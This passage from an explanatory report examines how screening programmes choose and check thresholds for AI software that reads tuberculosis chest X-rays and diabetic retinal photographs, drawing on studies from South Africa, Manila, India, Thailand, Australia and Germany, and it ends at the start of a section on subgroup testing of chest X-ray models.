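Giving everyone the sputum test finds only 65 cases because the test misses some. The developer's threshold of 50 has the lowest cost per case found. Lowering it to 5 finds 19 more cases for about $131,000, or roughly $6,900 each. A programme has to decide whether it can afford to find these extra cases. The figures do not include the people whom undetected patients go on to infect.

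### Why programmes cannot borrow a threshold

Copying a threshold from the manufacturer or a published study can give very poor results, though it is much easier than choosing one locally. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. They used 12 commercial products to read X-rays from 774 people in South Africa's national survey of 2017 to 2019, 258 with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. The best product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, had an AUROC of 0.90, and three products scored below 0.8.

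The products' scales had little in common. To catch about 90% of cases, Lunit needed a threshold of 0.07, while Nexus CXR, which ranked patients almost equally well, needed 0.48. At 0.5, the midpoint that some manufacturers recommend, the products' sensitivity ranged from under 50% to 89%, so a country that set several products to 0.5 would run very different screening programmes.

A threshold for a single product does not transfer reliably either. Version 7 of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3 to reach 90% sensitivity in the South African survey, whereas the threshold from an earlier evaluation of the same version was 50. A threshold of 50 would have caught only 64% of cases in the survey. Scott and colleagues pooled data from the same survey and four other South African community studies. They needed a threshold of 5 and found that 50 caught 62% of cases.

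*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) used X-rays from Vietnam, mostly of people aged 55 or over, almost none of whom had HIV. According to Qin and colleagues, three products had more than 95% sensitivity on those images but between 66% and 83% in South Africa at the same thresholds. In the Vietnamese test, the X-ray equipment also affected some products' performance.

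Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how ill the patients are. People with tuberculosis who go to a clinic with a long-standing cough tend to have advanced disease and high scores. Community screening also finds cases in people who feel well, and more than half of the tuberculosis cases in the five South African studies had no symptoms. The lungs of people without symptoms look closer to normal, so a threshold has to be much lower to catch them.

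WHO approval helps a tuberculosis programme decide which software to buy, but the programme still has to choose a threshold. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports that in 2025 WHO found six products met its performance standards, after the foundation FIND had tested them on its own platform.

### WHO's study design

WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*, sets out the official method in six main steps. "Calibration" here means choosing a threshold, rather than making predicted risks match observed ones. The toolkit is for programmes that have already decided to use the software and have digital X-ray equipment, trained staff and a laboratory.

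1. The programme defines where it will use the software and on whom. Triage in a city hospital, screening of miners and screening of a rural district may each need a separate study, because the patients differ.
2. It chooses a study design. A cross-sectional study enrols everyone eligible, one after another, before anyone knows who has tuberculosis. A case-control study selects people already known to have or not to have the disease, often from existing records. A programme can also combine the two, taking known cases from its records and recruiting people without the disease.
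3. It works out how many people it needs. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, the sample-size formula from the first section gives about 138 people with tuberculosis and as many without.
4. It collects an X-ray, a software score, basic clinical details and one or two sputum samples from every participant, whatever the score.
5. It uploads the results to a free online tool, along with the size of the population, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a sputum test. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and cost.
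6. It chooses a threshold that suits its aims and its budget.

The fourth step is the most demanding and important. If only high scorers gave sputum, the study would find no tuberculosis among low scorers, and even a poor threshold would seem to miss nobody. Even if everyone gives sputum, one sample per person may be too few. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine sputum test found only seven of 23 cases.

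WHO illustrates the last step with a fictional prison service where 3% of prisoners have tuberculosis and a sputum test costs $20. With a threshold of 10, the service would miss only 14 of about 3,000 cases, but would spend $1.8 million and test more than nine in ten prisoners. With a threshold of 99, it would spend about $63,000 and miss 93% of cases. The people running the service can use the tool to see what each threshold in between would cost, then choose one themselves.

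The cost of the study depends mostly on prevalence. At an expected sensitivity of 90%, a cross-sectional study needs 690 participants where 20% of people have tuberculosis, as in some clinics, but 6,900 at 2% and 27,600 at 0.5%. WHO budgets about $13 for each sputum test, so at 2% prevalence the tests alone would cost roughly $90,000. A single site running ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost three years to finish them. WHO warns that a cross-sectional study may be impractical where prevalence is below 1%.

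A case-control study needs only 276 people, and many of them may already have been tested. But patients from a tuberculosis clinic are usually sicker than the people a screening van would find, so a threshold chosen on their X-rays may be too high for screening. A survey of the general population is a better source of known cases, if the country has one.

To set one threshold for people with HIV and another for everyone else, a programme that expects a sensitivity of 70% needs 323 people with tuberculosis and 323 without it in each group, or 1,292 in total.

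### What a new threshold achieved in seven countries

In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested how much local thresholds help. They ran seven products on X-rays of 3,901 adults who came to outpatient clinics with a cough lasting at least two weeks. The clinics were in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam.

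With thresholds set to catch 90% of cases overall, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5% across the products. Three of them (CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR) met the target for a triage test of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Among 1,000 patients without tuberculosis, the product with the highest specificity would send 265 for a needless sputum test, and the one with the lowest would send 691.

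Performance also varied between countries. In the team's earlier analysis of five products and 3,927 people from the same clinics, a single CAD4TB threshold of about 36 caught 90% of cases overall. In individual countries, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 95.5% and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. The team also gave each country its own threshold, again aiming for 90% sensitivity, with the following results:

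| Country | Sensitivity at the shared threshold | Specificity at the country's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar | Above 90% | 76.7% to 80.9% |
| Philippines, Uganda, India | Below 90% | 64.4% to 68.3% |
| Tanzania | 80% | 47.6% |

In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, the shared threshold was lower than necessary, and raising it spared many healthy people a sputum test. In Tanzania, the threshold was too high and missed cases. Lowering it caught them, but more than half of the patients without tuberculosis would then have needed a sputum test. Three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with a positive Xpert result had low levels of bacteria in their sputum, which may explain why their X-rays were harder to read. The best product for Tanzania was qXR, with a specificity of 64%, so changing the product would have helped more than changing the threshold.

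New thresholds also helped most groups of patients, but Worodria and colleagues found three exceptions: people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had had tuberculosis before. In the earlier analysis, when CAD4TB was set to catch 90% of cases among people with HIV, its specificity was only 46%. The best product for this group reached 53%. Among people with past tuberculosis, no product exceeded 58%.

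Changing the threshold does not change how the software ranks patients, which limits how much it can help. HIV weakens the immune response that produces the typical holes in the lungs, so some people with both HIV and tuberculosis have X-rays that look almost normal. Past tuberculosis leaves scars that look like active disease. Older people are more likely to have such scars or other lung damage. In all three groups, the scores of people with and without tuberculosis overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

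In the South African survey, Qin and colleagues needed a qXR threshold of 0.14 to catch 90% of cases among people who had never had tuberculosis, and 0.34 among those who had. Even with separate thresholds, specificity was only 33% in people who had previously had tuberculosis, compared with 66% in those who had not. They did not find a statistically significant difference by HIV status, but only 142 participants were known to have HIV. Scott and colleagues' larger pool included 354 such people, and the AUROC was 0.76 among them, compared with 0.85 among other participants.

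A programme that ignores these limits can miss many cases. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026) describes a clinic for people with advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique, which used the national threshold of 0.5. The software flagged 58 of the 116 patients whom doctors diagnosed with tuberculosis. Laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of those diagnoses, so the true share of cases the software detected is uncertain. Relying on it to rule out tuberculosis would still be a serious risk, and Chen, Pan and colleagues argue that a low score should never delay a sputum test for such patients.

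They also doubt that retraining the software would be enough, because different lung infections can look alike on an X-ray in people with HIV. For people with past tuberculosis, they suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one. Another option is to combine the software's score with the patient's age, sex, HIV status and history. This raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity in one retrospective analysis, but nobody has yet tested a fixed version of such a model elsewhere.

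### Separate thresholds by age and sex

Even where subgroup thresholds work, the gain can be small. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used qXR to screen 52,835 people in and around towns and villages near Kampala, Uganda. For most of the study, they asked for sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.1. Of the 7,219 people with valid results, 382 tested positive.

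For each group, the team looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, so that finding one more case would take about 50 tests in every group. That score was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. The threshold was highest for older women because tuberculosis was less common in women and older people had more abnormalities from other causes.

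These four thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity (96.1%). A second, lower set of thresholds raised sensitivity from 83.5% to 85.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The thresholds would be easy to apply because staff already know each person's age and sex, but working them out took thousands of sputum tests. A small programme could not run that many tests alone and would have to use thresholds from a place like Kampala, which may not suit its own population.

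Sung and colleagues also had no sputum results for the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. They assumed that 0.1% of them, about 44 people, would have tested positive. At 0.3%, Uganda's estimated national prevalence, the number would be about 132. Because this group is so large, that difference alone lowers the estimated sensitivity of the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 from 79% to 66%, and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.83.

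Leaving low-risk people out of the analysis also distorts the results. The South African survey did not collect sputum from people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, so Qin and colleagues could not count any cases among them and probably overestimated sensitivity. Sung and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling also omits many healthy people whom the software would have cleared, which makes specificity look too low. Programmes should therefore be careful when comparing their own figures with published ones.

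### A cheaper method in Manila

Few screening programmes can test thousands of people with low scores. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and its research centre, Epicentre, used in Tondo. Tondo is a poor and very crowded district of Manila with more than 650,000 people. A truck with an X-ray machine visited its neighbourhoods about three times a week, and anyone aged 15 or over could be screened.

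From May to October 2022, before the software arrived, radiologists on site read the X-rays. They referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team then ran the same 641 images through the software, CAD4TB, and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so with a threshold of 27 the software would have referred the same share of people as the radiologists. The team thought staff would accept the software more readily if it did not change their workload. They started with a slightly lower threshold, 25, to catch more cases.

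The other limit was the laboratory's capacity to take about 30 samples a day from people the software referred. The truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. Referring more would have delayed results, which mattered because many people in Tondo move on quickly for work. Over the next year, the team changed the threshold twice.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive among those tested |
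|---|---|---|---|
| 25, for two weeks | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 (6%) |
| 28, for nearly eight months | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 of 2,585 (15%) |
| 32, from July 2023 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 of 1,377 (17%) |

The first change, to 28, simply brought referrals below the laboratory's limit. For the second, the team looked at how many cases the extra tests were finding. Of 473 people with scores from 28 to 31, seven had tuberculosis (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 with scores from 32 to 35 (3.5%). The team calculated that a threshold of 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed those seven of the 340 cases. That is 57 tests saved for each case missed, close to the 50 that Sung and colleagues used as their cut-off in Uganda.

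The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have been a much worse trade-off, saving 1,579 tests but missing 88 of the 340 cases, or one for every 18 tests saved. Choosing a local threshold therefore had a large benefit, even with such a simple method. Carnimeo and colleagues report a total of 14,739 people screened and 633 cases found, a yield of 4.3%. However, the numbers for the three thresholds add up to 13,740 people, which would make the yield 4.6%.

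Setting the first threshold required no new patients or extra sputum tests. WHO's cross-sectional design would require about 3,200 participants in a population with 4.3% prevalence, all giving sputum. At 30 tests a day, three days a week, the Manila laboratory would have needed about eight months to test them before the programme had a threshold. The project still had costs that a smaller programme might struggle to meet. Médecins Sans Frontières bought two more Xpert machines, hired technicians to run them and sent two staff to the developer's headquarters in the Netherlands for training.

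Interviews with ten health workers and five managers suggest that seeing the results also built trust. Staff at first resisted a higher threshold because they did not want to miss patients. They became more comfortable when they saw how few of the lowest-scoring people referred for testing had tuberculosis, and some valued having a radiologist who could still send a patient with a low score for testing.

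The main weakness is that matching the radiologists' referral rate does not measure accuracy. Two methods can each refer 35% of people and choose different people. The radiologists may also have missed cases, and the software could have missed just as many and still matched their referral rate.

Later monitoring did not fill the gap either, because most people below the threshold never gave sputum. Those with symptoms did, but 26% of the tuberculosis cases in a 2016 national survey had no symptoms. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% to 97%, but they calculated it only among people who had scored above the threshold. The count of seven cases lost by raising the threshold from 28 to 32 is reliable because the programme had tested people in that range, but the number it missed below 28 is unknown.

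The programme could have missed a substantial number of cases. While the threshold was 28, about 5,400 people scored below it. If 0.3% of them had undetected tuberculosis, the programme missed about 16 cases and caught 96%. If 1% did, it missed about 54 and caught 88%. One of the 53 people tested with scores from 24 to 27 had tuberculosis, so the rate does not seem to drop sharply just below the threshold, although that group is small and probably included many people with symptoms. The programme also lacked reliable HIV data, so it could not check how well the software worked for people with HIV, one of the groups for whom it works worst.

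Chen, Pan and colleagues recommend filling this gap by testing sputum from a random sample of low scorers and weighting the results. The Manila programme might have managed this after July 2023. With a threshold of 32, the software referred about 21 of every 87 people, which left room for six or seven random tests a day within the laboratory's original limit. Testing one in ten low scorers would have meant about 430 tests over four months. The resulting estimate of missed cases would have been rough, but much better than having none. Even if every test had been negative, the programme could only have said with 95% confidence that it was missing fewer than about 30 cases, compared with the 239 it found.

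### When the supplier updates the software

A carefully chosen threshold can stop working when the supplier releases a new version of the software. Before the Manila programme started, experts warned the team that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested the versions on X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City.

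Chen, Pan and colleagues report that an update shifted the software's score scale, raising the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so the software would have referred 769 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis instead of 542. A laboratory already working at its limit, like Manila's, could not have handled 42% more of these referrals. The update created extra work for users, and although a new threshold restored sensitivity to the 90% they needed, specificity was then not significantly better than with the old version.

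Chen, Pan and colleagues advise programmes to lock the version they have tested and to run any new version alongside it before switching, without acting on the new scores. Programmes should also check that the laboratory can handle the new referrals, and keep the option of returning to the old version. This depends on the supplier's cooperation, since a programme cannot retest software that changes without notice.

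Repeating the test need not be expensive for a programme that followed WHO's design, because it already has X-rays and sputum results for people with both high and low scores. It can run the stored images through the new version and choose a threshold in days, provided its patient population has not changed much. WHO's model consent form asks participants to allow the use of their anonymised X-rays in future studies after a software update. A programme that used Manila's method can also rescore its stored images and match the old referral rate, but it would still not know how many cases the new version misses among people who never gave sputum.

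## Diabetic eye screening in India, tested by a developer and by a public institute

In tuberculosis screening, the programme that uses the software also tests it. In diabetic eye screening, a developer and a prospective user have both published tests. Google checked its own product after years of use in southern India, and a public institute in the north compared several products before choosing one.

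Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. Doctors call this damage diabetic retinopathy and grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, but laser treatment and injections greatly reduce the risk. To find patients in time, a technician photographs the retina, and a specialist or software grades the picture. Programmes commonly refer everyone graded moderate or worse, and anyone with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. They also refer patients whose photographs are ungradable, meaning too dark or blurred to judge.

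### Google's check after 600,000 patients

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a group in Tamil Nadu, began working with Google in 2018 and has used the company's software, ARDA, to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the software's grades with those of specialists in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. They drew photographs at random from 45 hospitals, diabetes clinics and small eye centres about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. The final sample had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients, and three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

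The sample was random, so it included patients whom the software had cleared. This allowed the team to count the cases the software missed, which the Manila tuberculosis programme could not do.

For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but a moderate grade also leads to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease would have been referred. When the team added macular oedema to the target, the software failed to refer 3.7% of cases.

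Only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed severe disease, so only about half of the software's severe grades are correct. Among 1,000 patients with readable photographs, 37 have severe disease and the software finds 36 of them. It also gives a severe grade to 3.6% of the other 963, or about 35 people. A severe grade is therefore correct for 36 of 71 patients, or 51%. Some of the 35 patients wrongly graded as severe probably have moderate disease and need a referral anyway.

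Unreadable photographs were a bigger problem. ARDA rejected 20.9% of the sample, while the specialists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, ARDA rejected almost a third. At least 36% of the photographs met a criterion for referral, more than half of them because the software could not read them. The share of patients referred may have been different, since staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils if none was usable. Google had set a strict quality cut-off to keep the grades accurate, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle have its own.

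The study did not test the model in an unfamiliar population, because Google had trained ARDA on more than 130,000 images, some of them from three Indian hospital datasets. Several of the authors work for Google or its sister company Verily, and the rest include Aravind's own doctors, so the people who built and chose the product also evaluated it.

The team also kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. The excluded photographs were probably borderline cases, where software is most likely to be wrong. The graders looked at the same photographs as the software, so they could not see disease outside the camera's 45-degree field.

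Sampling on this scale is better at detecting a lasting decline than a sudden one. The 146 severe cases average about eight a quarter. If a new camera or a software update cut sensitivity to 80%, one quarter's sample would contain one or two missed cases, which could easily be chance. A jump in rejected photographs would show up much sooner, because the sample contains about 250 photographs a quarter and counting rejections doesn't require a diagnosis.

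Even so, Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large study of how an approved eye-screening product performs after deployment. They want other companies to publish the same kind of data, though they admit collecting it is costly.

### A public institute invites five companies

Researchers at the Postgraduate Institute of Medical Education and Research, a public teaching hospital in Chandigarh with no product of its own at stake, invited four Indian companies and one foreign one to have their software tested on the same patients (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*).

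One Indian company declined. A product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dropped out after interim results showed low specificity. The paper's abstract describes this as the company's decision, but the results section describes it as an exclusion. The paper does not name the product, so another hospital considering it cannot learn that it did badly. The paper names the three companies that stayed but randomly labels their results AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3, so a buyer can learn that the products differ a great deal but not which one to choose.

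The test ran from March to June 2021 on 250 people with diabetes, most of them at a rural primary health centre. An optometrist photographed their eyes with a low-cost portable camera, without drops to widen the pupils. Graders found retinopathy in 133 of the 484 readable eyes.

AI 1 flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, which would have sent nearly everyone to a specialist. Across the three products, sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and specificity from 14% to 96%. (The abstract gives 80% as the highest sensitivity, which is too low to be consistent with the number of eyes AI 1 flagged.) The institute chose AI 3, which found 91 of the 133 eyes with retinopathy (68% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 351 without it (96% specificity).

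These figures measure different things, so they don't show that ARDA is much better than AI 3. The Chandigarh team counted any retinopathy, including mild cases that may show only a few tiny bulges in the vessels, because the products reported severity in ways that could not be compared. Google's 97% was for severe disease, which is easier to see. Missing a mild case also does less harm, provided the patient comes back for the next screening.

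The Chandigarh team also handled disagreement differently from Aravind's. When its graders disagreed about whether an eye had retinopathy, a senior specialist reviewed the images and the team kept them. The team used one ophthalmologist's grades, which agreed closely with the specialist's, as the reference standard for every patient. Keeping the disputed images made the set of photographs more realistic than Aravind's, but the result depends heavily on one person's judgement.

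### Four months of changes and a mislabelled result

A committee of doctors, public health experts and engineers then told AI 3's developer what to change. The software needed to grade severity and macular oedema, apply referral guidelines and work with the camera. The company took four months to make these changes. A two-week pilot at two hospitals led to further changes, including a better internet connection, faster results and storage of the data on a government server.

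By then the software was a newer version than the one the institute had tested. The evidence on this version comes from a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, where a local optometrist used it on 343 patients between February and June 2022.

Duggal and colleagues report that the new version detected retinopathy with a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. They attribute the rise in sensitivity to the retraining and suggest that cataracts caused the fall in specificity. But these figures do not match the paper's counts. Graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software flagged only 124, so it cannot have detected 99.6% of them. The table shows how many eyes the software would have flagged under each reading of the figures.

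| | Labels as printed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 189 eyes with retinopathy | 188 | 122 |
| Flagged, of about 465 eyes without it | 164 | 2 |
| Total flagged | 352 | 124 |

Swapping the sensitivity and specificity labels gives exactly the reported total. The two predictive values also fit only if they are swapped, but the paper's figures for macular oedema and for referable disease are consistent as printed. The true sensitivity was therefore almost certainly 64.7% and the true specificity 99.6%.

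On that reading, the retraining did not make the software better at finding retinopathy. It missed 67 of the 189 eyes with retinopathy, about the same proportion as before. A health official who read only the abstract, which repeats the 99.6%, would think it missed almost none. The software did better on disease serious enough to refer, finding 79% of eyes with it, at a specificity of 98%. It found only nine of the 34 eyes with macular oedema, which the developer had just trained it to detect.

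The software also accepted almost every photograph. The graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software rejected only four in all. ARDA's strict cut-off refers people to a specialist when they may not need one, whereas a lax cut-off can give a patient with a cataract an all-clear based on a photograph that no expert would rely on.

Uneven lighting and power problems at the site had made 26% of photographs ungradable. The team sealed the windows of a room at each health centre and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen. With these and other changes, such as adjustable equipment and help with transport, 95.6% of images were gradable.

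The optometrist also improved with practice. Agreement between the software and the graders about image quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0 in February to 0.74 in June. A local test that ended after the first month would have underestimated what the software and camera could do.

### Nine of 64

The Moga team also phoned patients a month after screening to ask whether they had acted on the result. Of 64 people referred, only nine were known to have seen an eye doctor. Nine may be an overcount, because the paper also lists five patients who went to places with no eye service. The team reached only 28 of the 64, so some of the others may also have gone. Of the 19 who said they had not gone, 11 gave the harvest as the reason. Others mentioned a lack of time, money or family support.

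Suppose 100 people need a referral. If the software finds 79 of them and 14% of those see a doctor, about 11 people get specialist care. Raising the software's sensitivity to 97% would add two or three more, while doubling attendance to 28% would add about 11.

Software may also help with attendance. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a randomised trial in Rwanda in which AI assessment, with its result built into a wider referral process, increased the number of patients who took up a referral. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis that found a similar benefit across several programmes, but with low certainty and large differences between studies. They attribute much of the effect to changes in how clinics explained results and arranged appointments.

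### What each tester was in a position to see

Google's main advantage was scale. At the rate of severe disease in the Aravind sample, a test on 250 patients would include about eight severe cases, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 97% from one of 80%. The company also had photographs from dozens of sites over several years, and it could respond to a problem by changing the quality cut-off or retraining the model.

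But Google tested only its own product, so Aravind cannot learn from the results whether a competitor's software would have rejected fewer photographs. Brant and colleagues also count a referral as a success. They estimate that ARDA has led to the referral of at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, which is simply 3.7% of 600,000. They do not report how many of those patients reached a clinic or received treatment. If attendance was close to as low as in Moga, far fewer than 22,200 patients benefited.

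The Chandigarh institute could compare competing products on the same camera and follow patients after they left. It also found problems that stored images would not have revealed, such as the sunlight in the examination room and the harvest. However, it could not make a company stay in the test or inspect the software. It could only guess at the effects of retraining and cataracts when it tried to explain an apparent change in AI 3's results, which had probably not happened. The developer had the original outputs and could have checked the figures in minutes.

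### Thai clinics and the limits of accuracy

Developers can study the clinic as well as the model by sending people to observe, as Google did in Thailand before it published the Aravind results. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses using the company's software in 11 clinics. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the software was supposed to give in ten minutes.

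*MIT Technology Review* reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections held up the queue. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

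These problems would not have appeared in a test on stored photographs, and the product already had the CE mark, which also covered Thailand. Beede and colleagues therefore argue that any trial of a system's accuracy should be accompanied by a study of how people work with it. Google's team began designing new procedures with local staff, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. But Google did not quickly solve the problem of rejections, as the software's rejection rate in Tamil Nadu was also about a fifth over a period that ran to 2023.

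*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai trial of the software's accuracy, which included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Patients got their results on the spot, and regional retina specialists read every image afterwards as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference standard. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

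The comparison with regional specialists is more useful to a health ministry than sensitivity alone, because those specialists would otherwise read the photographs. But the trial, which Google helped to fund, excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, some because of ungradable images or poor eyesight, so specialists still had many people to see.

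### Is it the country or the camera?

A model from Singapore provides some evidence that retinal software can work in a very different population. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested it in a Zambian screening programme in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*. According to Seminara's *Using AI to Screen for Diabetic Retinopathy in Africa*, the developers had trained the model on 76,370 photographs from 13,099 patients. On 4,504 Zambian images, it had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89% for disease that needed a referral. It therefore performed almost as well as in its main validation in Singapore, where the figures were 91% and 92%.

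The commercial product, SELENA+, did worse in a rich country. In *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside ARDA and a Dutch product, RetCAD, on 188 photographs from 94 people in remote Western Australia, 70 per cent of whom were First Nations Australians.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Photographs rejected |
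|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA | 100% | 94.8% | 4 |
| RetCAD | 97.4% | 97.0% | 9 |
| SELENA+ | 91.7% | 80.8% | 24 |

Ophthalmologists could read 13 of the 24 photographs that SELENA+ rejected. Drinkwater and colleagues suggest that ethnicity may explain SELENA+'s lower specificity, because its training data came largely from Chinese patients. Their own breakdown does not fit that explanation well, because specificity was 90% among First Nations patients, close to the Zambian result, and 67% among other Australians. The second figure comes from only 48 photographs, but it suggests that the lower specificity had a cause other than the unfamiliar First Nations population. Possible causes include the camera and the use of a single photograph of each eye.

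ARDA also rejected 2% of these photographs, compared with 21% in Tamil Nadu. The Australian team used an automated camera, widened pupils where necessary, and had far fewer patients. With only 39 photographs of referable disease, the test was too small to estimate sensitivity well, but it was large enough to show a difference between one product and the other two. The results also did not match the products' regulatory status, since SELENA+ and RetCAD had Australian approval and ARDA's makers had not applied for it.

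Screening can work poorly even in a well-equipped hospital. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two products on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes centre in Germany, whose pupils were not widened for the photographs. One was IDx-DR, the first product of its kind approved by the FDA. It found 90% of referable cases among patients for whom it gave a result. But it rejected the photographs of a quarter of patients, and another 8% had too few photographs for it to analyse. Counting all of these patients, it correctly identified only 53% of cases.

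The lower figure counts each patient without a result as a missed case. In practice the hospital would refer those patients, so the failures would create extra work. IDx-DR would have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist. Programmes need the higher figure to judge the software and the lower one to judge how much screening it can actually do.

RetCAD's sensitivity was 70% in Germany, compared with 97% for the same version in Australia. Part of the gap probably comes from the reference standard. In Germany, ophthalmologists examined each patient's eyes directly through widened pupils, and could find disease that the photographs did not show. An ophthalmologist who graded the German photographs alone had a sensitivity of only 78%. Tests whose reference standard is also based on photographs, as at Aravind, cannot detect cases missed for this reason.

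RetCAD produces a continuous score, so Poschkamp and colleagues in Germany could choose a new threshold. This raised sensitivity to 94% and cut missed severe cases from 13 to two, but specificity dropped from 94% to 69%. They chose the threshold and measured its effect on the same patients, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They could not adjust the threshold for IDx-DR, which reports only a grade.

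Reviews provide mixed evidence on whether accuracy varies with a country's income level. Joseph, Selvaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based automated diabetic retinopathy screening in real-world settings*, pooled 34 studies and found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% on gradable images. Accuracy varied with the country's income level and the type of camera. But *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* found almost the same sensitivity in lower- and middle-income countries (95.4%) as in high-income ones (95.6%). The high-income figure is based on only 489 patients, so the review could have missed a moderate difference.

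Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection*, pooled 47 studies that had tested software on new patients. The AUROC for referable disease was 0.959. Results varied with the region, the reference standard, and whether staff widened patients' pupils and checked image quality. Poorer clinics often have cheaper cameras and fewer trained staff, so differences in photography may explain differences in results between countries. Very few studies come from low-income countries, so the reviews are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

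An accuracy figure for gradable images excludes every patient whose photograph the software rejected. Poor lighting and untreated cataracts make rejections more common, so the figure may not reflect the main disadvantage poorer clinics face.

The choice of software matters here as much as the camera does. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy* (Chen, Chan and Chan, 2026) lists a Finnish study that ran 21 algorithms on handheld-camera photographs of the same 156 patients. The share of images rejected ranged from zero to 28.2%, depending on the algorithm. A programme can measure this by running a few hundred of its own photographs through each product before paying anyone to grade them. A grader would then need to check the photographs that some products rejected and others accepted, because a product that rejects almost nothing may, like the one in Moga, be reading pictures it should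 have rejected.

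## Chest X-ray models and the limits of subgroup testing by developers

Most of the eye-screening studies scored all patients together, and a good average can hide a model's failure in one group. Many experts therefore want developers to test their models on subgroups before selling them and to publish the results. Researchers have been able to study how well those results apply to other hospitals because hospitals in several countries have released large sets of labelled chest X-rays.

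### Why developers seem well placed to test

A developer with a lot of labelled data can test a model on groups of patients that a small clinic would take years to assemble. One public dataset from Boston has 357,167 chest X-rays, and a test set of 15% of them includes more than 8,000 from Black patients. Every buyer can then use the results from one round of tests, and the developer can retrain the model if it performs badly for a group.

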